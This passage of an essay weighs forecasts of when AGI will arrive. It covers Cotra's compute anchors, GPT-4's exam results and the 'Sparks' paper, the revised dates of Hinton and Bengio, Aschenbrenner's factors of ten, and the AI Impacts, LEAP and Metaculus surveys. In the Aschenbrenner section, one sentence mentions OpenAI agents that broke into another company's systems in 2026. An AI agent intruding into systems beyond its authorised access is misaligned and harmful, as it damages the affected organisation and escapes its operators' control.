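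Cotra's 2022 revision had not corrected the assumed rate of algorithmic progress either. When she published it, a reader asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double only every two and a half years, since others thought it was doubling every year. In a later discussion on Astral Codex Ten, a reader pointed out that none of her changes simply raised this rate. Her dates did move earlier, which was the right direction if AGI is now near, but mostly for other reasons.

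When Crox put Epoch's better growth rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's anchors also gives a date of about 2030. If the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms. Cotra's anchor for medium tasks, 3 × 10³⁴, is some 250,000 times larger, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach it in a little over five years.

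Alexander notes that 2030 matches what people in the field now expect. This is weak support for the model, because those people have seen the same trends and many of them read Cotra's report. The corrected date also depends on her guesses about the brain. The same arithmetic suggests that developers have already passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ operations without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was probably too low. There is no evidence yet on whether the middle anchors are also too low.

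Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had argued in 2022 that a more general fault was Cotra's use of single values, not ranges, for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. A model that allowed for much faster algorithmic progress would have given early dates a higher probability than the 8% she gave to 2030, and would also have raised the probability of very late dates.

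The corrected growth rates cannot continue for long. If the 2025 run cost half a billion dollars and computing gets cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, reaching the medium-task anchor in 2030 would cost about $100 billion, which is within her ceiling. Reaching the evolution anchor at the same pace would take until about 2037 and cost more than $50 trillion, well above the yearly output of the United States. If AGI needs that much computation, its arrival will depend on cheaper chips or better algorithms and could still be many decades away.

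## GPT-4 and the claim that AGI was near

Cotra moved her median to 2040 because of trends she had followed for years. In the spring of 2023, some of the most famous researchers in AI moved their dates much further, largely because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

### GPT-4's exam results

Unlike OpenAI's earlier language models, GPT-4 accepted images as well as text, and it did far better on exams written for people. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) tested an earlier GPT model on the multiple-choice part of the American exam for new lawyers. That model easily beat random guessing but trailed human candidates by about 17%. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth of candidates on the whole exam. The table compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, the model behind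 the original ChatGPT.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 213 of 400 (about 10th percentile) | 298 of 400 (about 90th percentile) |
| Graduate entrance exam, mathematics | about 25th percentile | about 80th percentile |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st to 33rd percentile | 99th to 100th percentile |
| School calculus exam (AP Calculus BC) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| School literature exam (AP English Literature) | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
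| Hard programming puzzles (Leetcode) | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

GPT-4 also answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects better in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili than GPT-3.5 did in English. But it did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on hard programming puzzles and no better on the literature exam. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was less capable than people in many real situations, made up facts, and did not learn from experience.

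GPT-4's bar exam result became its best known, but it was misleading. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2023), Eric Martínez showed that GPT-4's ranking in the top tenth came from a comparison with people who take the exam in February, many of whom failed it in July. According to the summary in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), GPT-4 ranked at the 68th percentile among July candidates and the 45th among qualified lawyers. On the written parts, which are closest to a lawyer's work, it ranked at the 15th percentile among qualified lawyers.

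OpenAI also reported that GPT-4's training data included a minority of the exam questions, so it scored each exam again without them and published the lower score. This check may have missed close variants of the questions. Outsiders could not look for them because OpenAI kept the training data secret, along with the model's size and the computing power used. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critique of language models in legal practice, argues that the training data probably included old bar questions with their answers, but it wrongly states that OpenAI did not say whether it had checked.

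The report's predictions of GPT-4's performance mattered more to forecasters than the model's exam results. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the short programming problems in a test set, and recorded those predictions before training ended. This supported Cotra's assumption that performance improves steadily with computing power. However, nobody knows what loss corresponds to doing a lawyer's job, and OpenAI admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

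### The "Sparks" paper

Researchers at Microsoft began testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022. In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published their findings in a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Following a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994, they defined intelligence as a general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience.

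Bubeck's team mostly gave GPT-4 unusual tasks that were unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several. The team asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. It suggested spacing the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop flat on top. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a program that estimated a person's risk of diabetes from their age, sex, weight, height and blood tests. The team also let it use tools such as a search engine, and tested whether it could follow what other people believe. In one story, Bob moves Alice's file to another folder without telling her, and GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder.

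In the best-designed test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and it wrote a program that did so. They then deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to turn the picture back into a unicorn, which it did. A model that had only memorised a unicorn program would have struggled with this, because the task required working out which shapes in the remaining code made up the head.

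The paper also described GPT-4's failures at length. It often got short sums wrong when it had to answer at once, but did much better if it wrote out the steps. When the researchers asked for a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first, it wrote a last line that made no sense. They blamed these failures on the way language models write, one word at a time with no chance to go back, which causes trouble whenever the beginning of an answer depends on the end. The psychologists' list includes planning, which GPT-4 did poorly, and learning from experience, which OpenAI itself said the model could not do.

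Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but still incomplete version of an AGI system. This claim is weaker than many readers supposed. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate*, for example, reported that the paper claimed a system "demonstrates" AGI. The paper's title encouraged such readings, and Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they chose it to capture other researchers' imagination.

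The most serious objection was that outside researchers could not repeat the tests. Microsoft had used a version not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, and said that the public version was less powerful. The examples were also hand-picked, and one good answer about eggs does not show how often the model would do as well with other objects. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning research papers into publicity, and noted that the paper described its own approach as subjective and informal. Lifewire's *Why it matters that GPT-4 shows signs of artificial general intelligence* pointed out that Microsoft also had a financial interest as a backer of OpenAI.

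Other critics doubted that such tests measure intelligence at all. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) connects the debate to an argument the AI researcher François Chollet made in 2019. Chollet held that a benchmark score measures skill, which developers can increase with enough training data, and does not prove a general ability to reason. This is a strong objection to the exam results but a weaker one to the unicorn test, which was so odd that no developer would have trained for it. Still, a few dozen odd tasks cannot show how general the ability is.

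### Brooks on GPT-4

On 1 January 2023, Rodney Brooks told people to calm down about language models. He repeated the advice in *What Will Transformers Transform?*, nine days after GPT-4's release. He expected valuable tools and a good deal of damage, but no very powerful AI in the near future. *Rodney Brooks sounds a cautionary note about GPTs* (2023) reproduces part of his list of earlier advances that had made people expect AGI too soon, including the computers of the 1960s, search algorithms, early neural networks and a chess program.

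In May IEEE Spectrum published an interview with Brooks by Glenn Zorpette. Its headline, reproduced in *Rodney Brooks Talks about AI* (2023), was "Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already". Brooks applied his old distinction between performance and competence. Tangermann's *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize* quotes his view that language models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from knowing what it should be. He did not expect them to become AGI, because they had no underlying model of the world and no connection to it.

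Brooks's description fits GPT-4's invented facts, which sounded right but were wrong. It fits the unicorn test less well, because the model needed at least some idea of where a horn goes. Brooks and Bubeck therefore disagreed about how far such abilities extend, which a larger set of unfamiliar tasks could have tested.

Like Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts, the list is a reason to doubt that AGI was near, but it is a weaker reason in GPT-4's case because a single model could attempt so many kinds of task. Brooks was right that this breadth did not make GPT-4 an AGI, but he gave little reason to think that better versions of the same design would stay far from AGI.

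### Hinton and Bengio change their dates

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. In a March 2023 CBS interview, quoted in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, he said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. By May, he had left Google to warn about AI's dangers. He said then that he used to think a machine with greater general intelligence than a person was 30 to 50 years away, but that it might now be only five years away, according to KUNC's *The godfather of AI warns of AI possibly outperforming humans* (2023). His most quoted range is 5 to 20 years, though Technology Times reported that when he gave it, he added that he would not rule out one or two years, or 100.

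Hinton gave several reasons. A chatbot at Google had seemed to understand a joke he told it. He told the BBC that GPT-4 already had far more general knowledge than any person (Fortune, 2023). He had also come to believe that digital intelligence is probably better than biological intelligence. Many copies of a program can learn different things and share them almost instantly, while people have to talk, which transmits about 39 bits a second. This last reason concerns how quickly AI would overtake people after matching them, and is little help in predicting when it will match them.

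Hinton's predicted dates did not get steadily earlier after 2023, although news reports have said they did. His 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years meant 2028 to 2043. Early in 2024 he gave AI a 50% chance of becoming smarter than people within 20 years, or by 2044. Analytics India Magazine attributed the change to faster progress, but the new estimate was, if anything, more cautious. In April 2025 he gave 4 to 19 years, or 2029 to 2044, which was a year later at both ends than his 2023 range. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* still called this a significant acceleration. Hinton did sound more confident about the early part of the range, and said there was a good chance of superintelligence within ten years.

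In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), Yoshua Bengio wrote that he used to think human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but now expected it in 5 to 20 years "with 90% confidence". When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within two months he decided that such systems had more or less mastered language. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought would need new techniques. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had only used more computing power and more or better data. He had also been working for two years on a method that he hoped would close the remaining gap.

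Taken literally, Bengio's range leaves a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives before 2028, after 2043, or never. This is very confident for someone who had recently thought that it could take centuries. His surprise at GPT-4 can't justify the whole change. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said that researchers had expected something like GPT-4 in 10 to 20 years and human-level AI in perhaps 50. If GPT-4 came 10 to 20 years early and the remaining work still took as long as expected, human-level AI would have been 30 to 40 years away. To reach an estimate of 5 to 20 years, he also had to believe that the remaining work would take much less time than he had thought. GPT-4's progress without a new design gave him some reason to believe this, but he was partly relying on hopes for his own unfinished research.

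Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because they had spent decades in the same field and were reacting to the same chatbots. Survey respondents and users of the forecasting site Metaculus also moved their dates earlier around this time. In July, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

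### The claim that AGI had already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig gave the earliest date of all in October 2023, when they argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a former research director there, was at Stanford. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run any kind of program. In the same way, they wrote, people decades later would recognise the models of 2023 as the first true AGI.

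Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called the models general in five ways. The models cover any topic that people write about online, perform many kinds of task, handle images and sound as well as text, and work in dozens of languages. They can also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples, which Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered especially important. Older AI systems did only the tasks their engineers had planned for, whereas users could make up new tasks for ChatGPT on the spot.

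Like Brooks, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warned against assuming that a model has the wider competence of a person who performs as well, and they did not rely on exam results. They granted that models at the time were not qualified to be lawyers or doctors, made simple arithmetic mistakes, and invented court cases. They held that AGI required breadth and reasonable competence, and that fixing every flaw would amount to building a superintelligence.

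That last step is the weak point of the argument. The gap between a model that invents court cases and a superintelligence is wide, and an ordinary competent lawyer falls somewhere in the middle. The claim also covered only tasks that someone can state in words and score. Running a legal case for six months is hard to state and score that way, and most definitions of AGI require it.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) treated the essay as another in a long line of premature announcements. *AGI Defined* reports that researchers at Google led by Meredith Ringel Morris took a middle position. They graded systems separately for breadth and skill, and rated the leading models of 2023 as "emerging AGI". This grading settles most of the argument, because both sides could agree that the models were broad but not very skilled. The claim that AGI arrived in 2023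 does little to help predict when AI will be able to do most people's jobs.

### Aschenbrenner's factors of ten

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, used GPT-4 as one point on a trend. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His argument has four steps:

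1. Measure how much AI improved between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, in factors of ten.
2. Extend the same trends from GPT-4 to the end of 2027.
3. Note that the two periods contain about the same number of factors of ten.
4. Conclude that AI's abilities will grow about as much again.

He divided the improvement into gains from training compute, from algorithms and from what he called "unhobbling", and gave numbers only for the first two. Unhobbling covers changes that make a model more useful without making the underlying network much better, such as letting it reason step by step before it answers.

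| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 times very likely, 1,000 times plausible |
| Better algorithms | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times, best guess 100 |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | about 30,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, best guess 100,000 |
| Usability | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to an agent that works like a remote employee |

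The numbers come from trends in computing power and algorithms, each of which improves roughly threefold a year. Together they multiply effective compute by about ten each year. Four years of this growth would give a factor of 10,000, but the period from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027 is nearly five years, which gives a factor close to his best guess of 100,000.

Aschenbrenner listed what limited the usefulness of 2024's models. They had no long-term memory, could hardly use a computer, and could think usefully for only a few hundred words, which he compared to a few minutes of human thought. At 100 words a minute, several months of full-time thought would take millions of words, about 10,000 times as many. In experiments with the board game Hex, using about 15 times as much computing power during play had made up for using a tenth as much in training. If language models behaved similarly,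 10,000 times as much thinking would have the same effect as about 1,000 times as much computing power in training.

Aschenbrenner's growth assumptions have held up well. Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold yearly growth in computing power and threefold in algorithms almost exactly match his. If the largest training run of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, it was 12 to 60 times the size of GPT-4's, and two more years of 3.6-fold growth would bring the largest run to about 160 to 800 times. He was also right about usability. Developers now train models to reason at length before answering, ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 could use a computer. His main worry was that developers would run out of text to train on and progress would stall. Progress has not stalled so far, partly because developers also train models on problems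 whose answers a computer can check.

The argument is weaker when it moves from computing power to ability. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever secondary-school pupil, and expected another jump of that size to produce something better than an expert with a doctorate. But nothing guarantees that each tenfold increase in computing power is worth the same number of school years. GPT-4 reached the top of a biology olympiad but solved only three of 45 hard programming puzzles, a combination that doesn't resemble a pupil of any age. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that it was uneven, but blamed most of its weaknesses on poor usability. If some of them come from the network itself, a model with 100,000 times GPT-4's effective compute could be superhuman at many things and still unable to do a researcher's whole job.

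His forecast is also less definite than people often make it sound. He wrote both that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the world was on course for it, and he gave no probability. He defined AGI as AI that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, but he also expected it to automate nearly every job that people can do remotely, which is a higher standard. He allowed that robotics might take longer. He thought automating AI research would be enough, because millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

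Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. The fund shows he is willing to act on his beliefs, but it also gives him a reason to persuade others. Its returns will not show whether his forecast is right, because shares in chip makers and power companies can rise sharply without AGI.

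### How far GPT-4 was from AGI

Some people who tried GPT-4 in its first weeks underestimated it, because developers had not yet learned how to get its best performance. Aschenbrenner cites METR's tests on tasks that a model must carry out by itself. The base model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and by 2024 further training and better tools had raised the share to nearly 40%. On competition mathematics problems, GPT-4's score rose from about 50% to 72% in later versions.

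GPT-4 was far from AGI by any definition that requires an AI to do a whole job. METR later estimated that it could complete only half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By May 2026, the best model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. If models that can handle much longer tasks are still not AGI, anyone who thought in 2023 that GPT-4 needed only a few fixes to get there was badly wrong. The "Sparks" paper made the more careful claim that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI. That could still turn out to be right, but only if the systems that eventually do all human work descend from GPT-4.

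Hinton's and Bengio's ranges don't begin until 2028, so they could still be right. The size of the improvement since GPT-4 is some evidence that they were right to abandon their old dates, since neither had expected even GPT-4 so soon, but it is much weaker evidence that AGI will arrive within the 20 years they gave as an upper limit. A model that works reliably for three hours is most of the way to matching a human expert if the hard part of the job is staying on course, but perhaps not even close if the hard part is learning from months of experience, which GPT-4 could not do at all.

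## What surveys, expert panels and forecasting sites have said since 2016

Hinton and Bengio changed their dates in public, but two researchers are too few to show what the rest of their field believes. AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The researchers' median date for machines that outdo people at every task stayed near 2060 until 2022, then fell to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in December 2024. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect AGI in the early 2030s, while the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect it around the middle of the century.

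### AI Impacts' four surveys

AI Impacts asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. It also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so their answers are conditional forecasts. Because "every task" includes physical ones, HLMI is harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions.

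| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of machines doing every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first survey, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of its questions. Both surveyed people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences and a journal for the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The added group had similar opinions to the others, so the larger sample does not explain the earlier date.

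AI Impacts surveyed researchers in December 2024 but did not publish the survey until September 2026. The researchers' date of 2042 therefore predates the progress of 2025 and 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 answers, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

To combine the answers, AI Impacts starts with three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, for instance 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. It fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to the three points, which supplies a probability for every other year. Then it averages all the respondents' probabilities year by year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 90%, a 40% and a 20% chance of arriving by 2042. The average is

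(0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) ÷ 3 = 0.5

and the group's date is 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably come later. This method gives extreme answers less influence than Martin Ford's averaging of dates did, because someone who moves from 2200 to 2300 hardly changes their probability for 2042.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. For example, a gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it cannot represent the belief that HLMI may never arrive.

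The form of the question affects the result more than the choice of curve does. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. It gives the other half fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asks for probabilities. In 2023 the median wait was 17 years (2040) among people who named years and 34 years (2057) among people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts does not know which form is more accurate, so it weights them equally, which gives its combined date of 2047.

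The fall from 2060 to 2047 is still real, because even the 34-year wait was shorter than the 37 years that all respondents together gave in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the two surveys. Researchers' dates for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good school history essay, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

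Much of this contrast comes from the different lengths of the waits. If a task seemed seven years away in mid-2022, moving its date one year earlier would put it just under five years away in October 2023. That wait is about a third shorter, and the wait for HLMI shrank by a similar proportion, from 37 years to 24. The comparison with 2016 is harder to explain. In a peer-reviewed version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) compared 18 tasks with the first survey and found that researchers now expected 15 of them later than they had in 2016. A person can consistently expect most tasks later and all tasks sooner, since the HLMI date depends only on the last task to be automated. But the researchers were not simply adjusting their forecasts because AI had beaten their earlier predictions, and some of the change may have been a reaction to the excitement over ChatGPT.

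The peer-reviewed paper also describes an indirect estimate. AI Impacts asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. If an area covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same speed. The median result was 19 years, close to the direct answer for HLMI. However, this method concerns one area of AI at a time, and someone who misjudges the distance to human level will make the same mistake in both answers.

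### All tasks or all occupations

The last column of the table comes from a question about the "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people can. In every survey, the date for this has been at least 56 years later than the date for all tasks. The date for all occupations should be about the same or earlier, because if a machine does each of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, it can presumably do the surgeon's job.

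Differences between respondents cannot explain this, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023 it put the question about tasks to 1,714 people and the one about occupations to 774.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may be estimating when employers will adopt the machines, although the question tells them not to. Only the question about tasks asks them to assume that science continues undisturbed. The question about occupations also comes after respondents have dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expect to be among the last automated.

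The rest of the survey doesn't fit well with the explanation based on physical work. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house within 17 years, sooner than they expected AI to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal (22 years). When they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most answers (91) were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). These jobs are mostly mental work, and many respondents were presumably naming something close to their own work.

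The missing assumption that science continues undisturbed could explain forecasts decades later only if respondents thought a lasting disruption quite likely. The order of the questions is a more plausible cause, because someone who has just thought of a particular job that is hard to automate will find it harder to believe that machines could soon do every job. AI Impacts could check this by asking the same series of questions before the one about tasks.

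Most headlines leave out the later date, the one for all occupations. When Grace (2022) announced the result of the second survey, she acknowledged that leaving out the answers about occupations biased the headline figure. If AI Impacts combined both sets of answers from December 2024, the median would fall somewhere between 2042 and 2098. Both dates have moved earlier since 2022, by 18 years for all tasks and 66 years for all occupations. Researchers clearly expect AI to advance sooner than they used to, but the surveys are a much less reliable guide to when.

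### Who takes part

With a response rate of 10 or 15%, the people who answered may differ from those who did not. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who led the surveys, argues that the rate is normal for a survey of this size and that the bias is probably small. AI Impacts pays respondents (she mentions $50 each), and its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who answered at least one question that year, 95% reached the end.

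AI Impacts also looked up details of people who had not replied. Authors who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to take part as the average author, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so the published date is slightly too late. Correcting for this would move the date by less than a year, even if half of all authors had studied in Asia.

A more serious gap is that the AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, Portfolio reports, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which the survey draws its sample. People who have seen unreleased models may well give earlier dates. They may know more, but they also have money and reputation invested in the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of a similar bias in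 surveys of AI experts generally, since people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can do.

Most respondents are also not specialists in the question. In 2023, only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

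The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the full definition of AGI that Lee summarised. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It must do so at no more than five times the human cost.

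The word "every" makes this definition demanding. A system that outperformed the best programmers, accountants and translators but only matched an average judge would not meet it. A footnote on the same page instead describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so journalists could quote two standards from one source.

Because the experts gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, their overall chance is lower for every date, not just for 2050:

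| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The experts gave an 80% chance, so their unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the values for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional median is roughly 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047, which implies an unconditional chance of about 40% by that year.

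A vote is easier to score than AGI itself, but a forecast of the vote can differ from a forecast of AGI. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks sceptics will take three more years to accept it, should answer 2048. The forum post *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* criticises a related error in how the institute reported an earlier LEAP question. The question asked what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been rapid, and the institute presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would correctly answer 20%. The institute changed the wording of its report but maintained that its main findings stood. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for a probability, though it is still the probability of a vote.

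Forecasts also vary widely around the median. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in 2025 a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

The experts gave a late date for AGI even though they expect AI to keep improving over the next few years. They gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. They therefore expect some twenty years or more to pass between AI that can reliably do a day's programming and AI that outdoes the best professionals in every office job. They have also raised their estimates of AI's impact. The institute asked in 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, how large that impact would be by 2040. Among experts who answered both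 times, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", on the level of electricity, grew from 38% to 53%.

The AGI question was new in 2026, so nobody can say whether the panel's date has moved. The Forecasting Research Institute's next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June and covered AI's dangers. The institute planned to cover AI's benefits in the survey after that.

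### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's predicted dates can shift within days of news. In each of its two main AGI questions, users forecast when a single system will pass four tests.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-only Turing test | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, against judges who try to expose it |
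| Knowledge and common sense | Score 90% on sentences whose meaning depends on common sense | Average 90% on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each |
| Mathematics or programming | Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Game or physical task | Explore every room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |
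| Median on 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

As with other checklists, passing these tests would not settle whether a system is AGI. The tests are also so specific that an answer may depend on details that have little to do with general intelligence. AI companies have no commercial reason to limit a model to 100 hours of practice at a game from 1984, so the easier question could stay open long after AI has become more capable than the question requires.

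Grace and colleagues report that the Metaculus median was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, presumably for the harder question. By July 2026 the Metaculus date had moved later, to October 2032. Samotsvety, a small group of successful forecasters, had a median of 2043 in 2023.

The passage of time can explain most of the move from 2031 to 2032, so users had not necessarily become more pessimistic. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each future year, the median wait never gets shorter. Someone who expects it in six years, and sees a year pass without it, should still expect it in six years, so their date becomes a year later. It is more surprising that a year of rapid progress in software did not outweigh this effect. The model car may be the reason, because forecasters can infer little about robot hands from better programming and mathematics. If Brooks is right that the dexterity of deployed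 robots will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036, Metaculus's date is probably too early, however good the software becomes.

### Why the dates differ

| Group | When asked | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
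| LEAP experts | April and May 2026 | Top-tenth performance in every non-physical occupation | 2050 if it happens by 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters | April and May 2026 | The same | 2047 if it happens by 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | Four tests, one of them for a robot | 2032 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. Metaculus's four tests are much easier than outdoing people at every task, and its users give the earliest date. In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers using an even looser definition, a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer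 falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52.4% also said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore believe both that it needs one and that AGI either exists already or will arrive within five years. With only 103 respondents, the poll is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe.

Differences in definition cannot explain why LEAP's experts gave a later date than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to do everything more cheaply than a person. HLMI should therefore take longer, but the researchers' date for it was eight years before the experts' conditional date for AGI. The researchers also answered more than a year earlier, before much of the progress the panel had seen.

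Some of this reversal probably comes from who is on the panel, since LEAP includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. Economists may give more weight to how long earlier technologies took to change the economy, while AI researchers may give more weight to how quickly models have improved. The wording also matters, because LEAP's question covers every occupation and requires a product on sale and a majority vote. This directs attention to obstacles, much as AI Impacts' question about occupations does.

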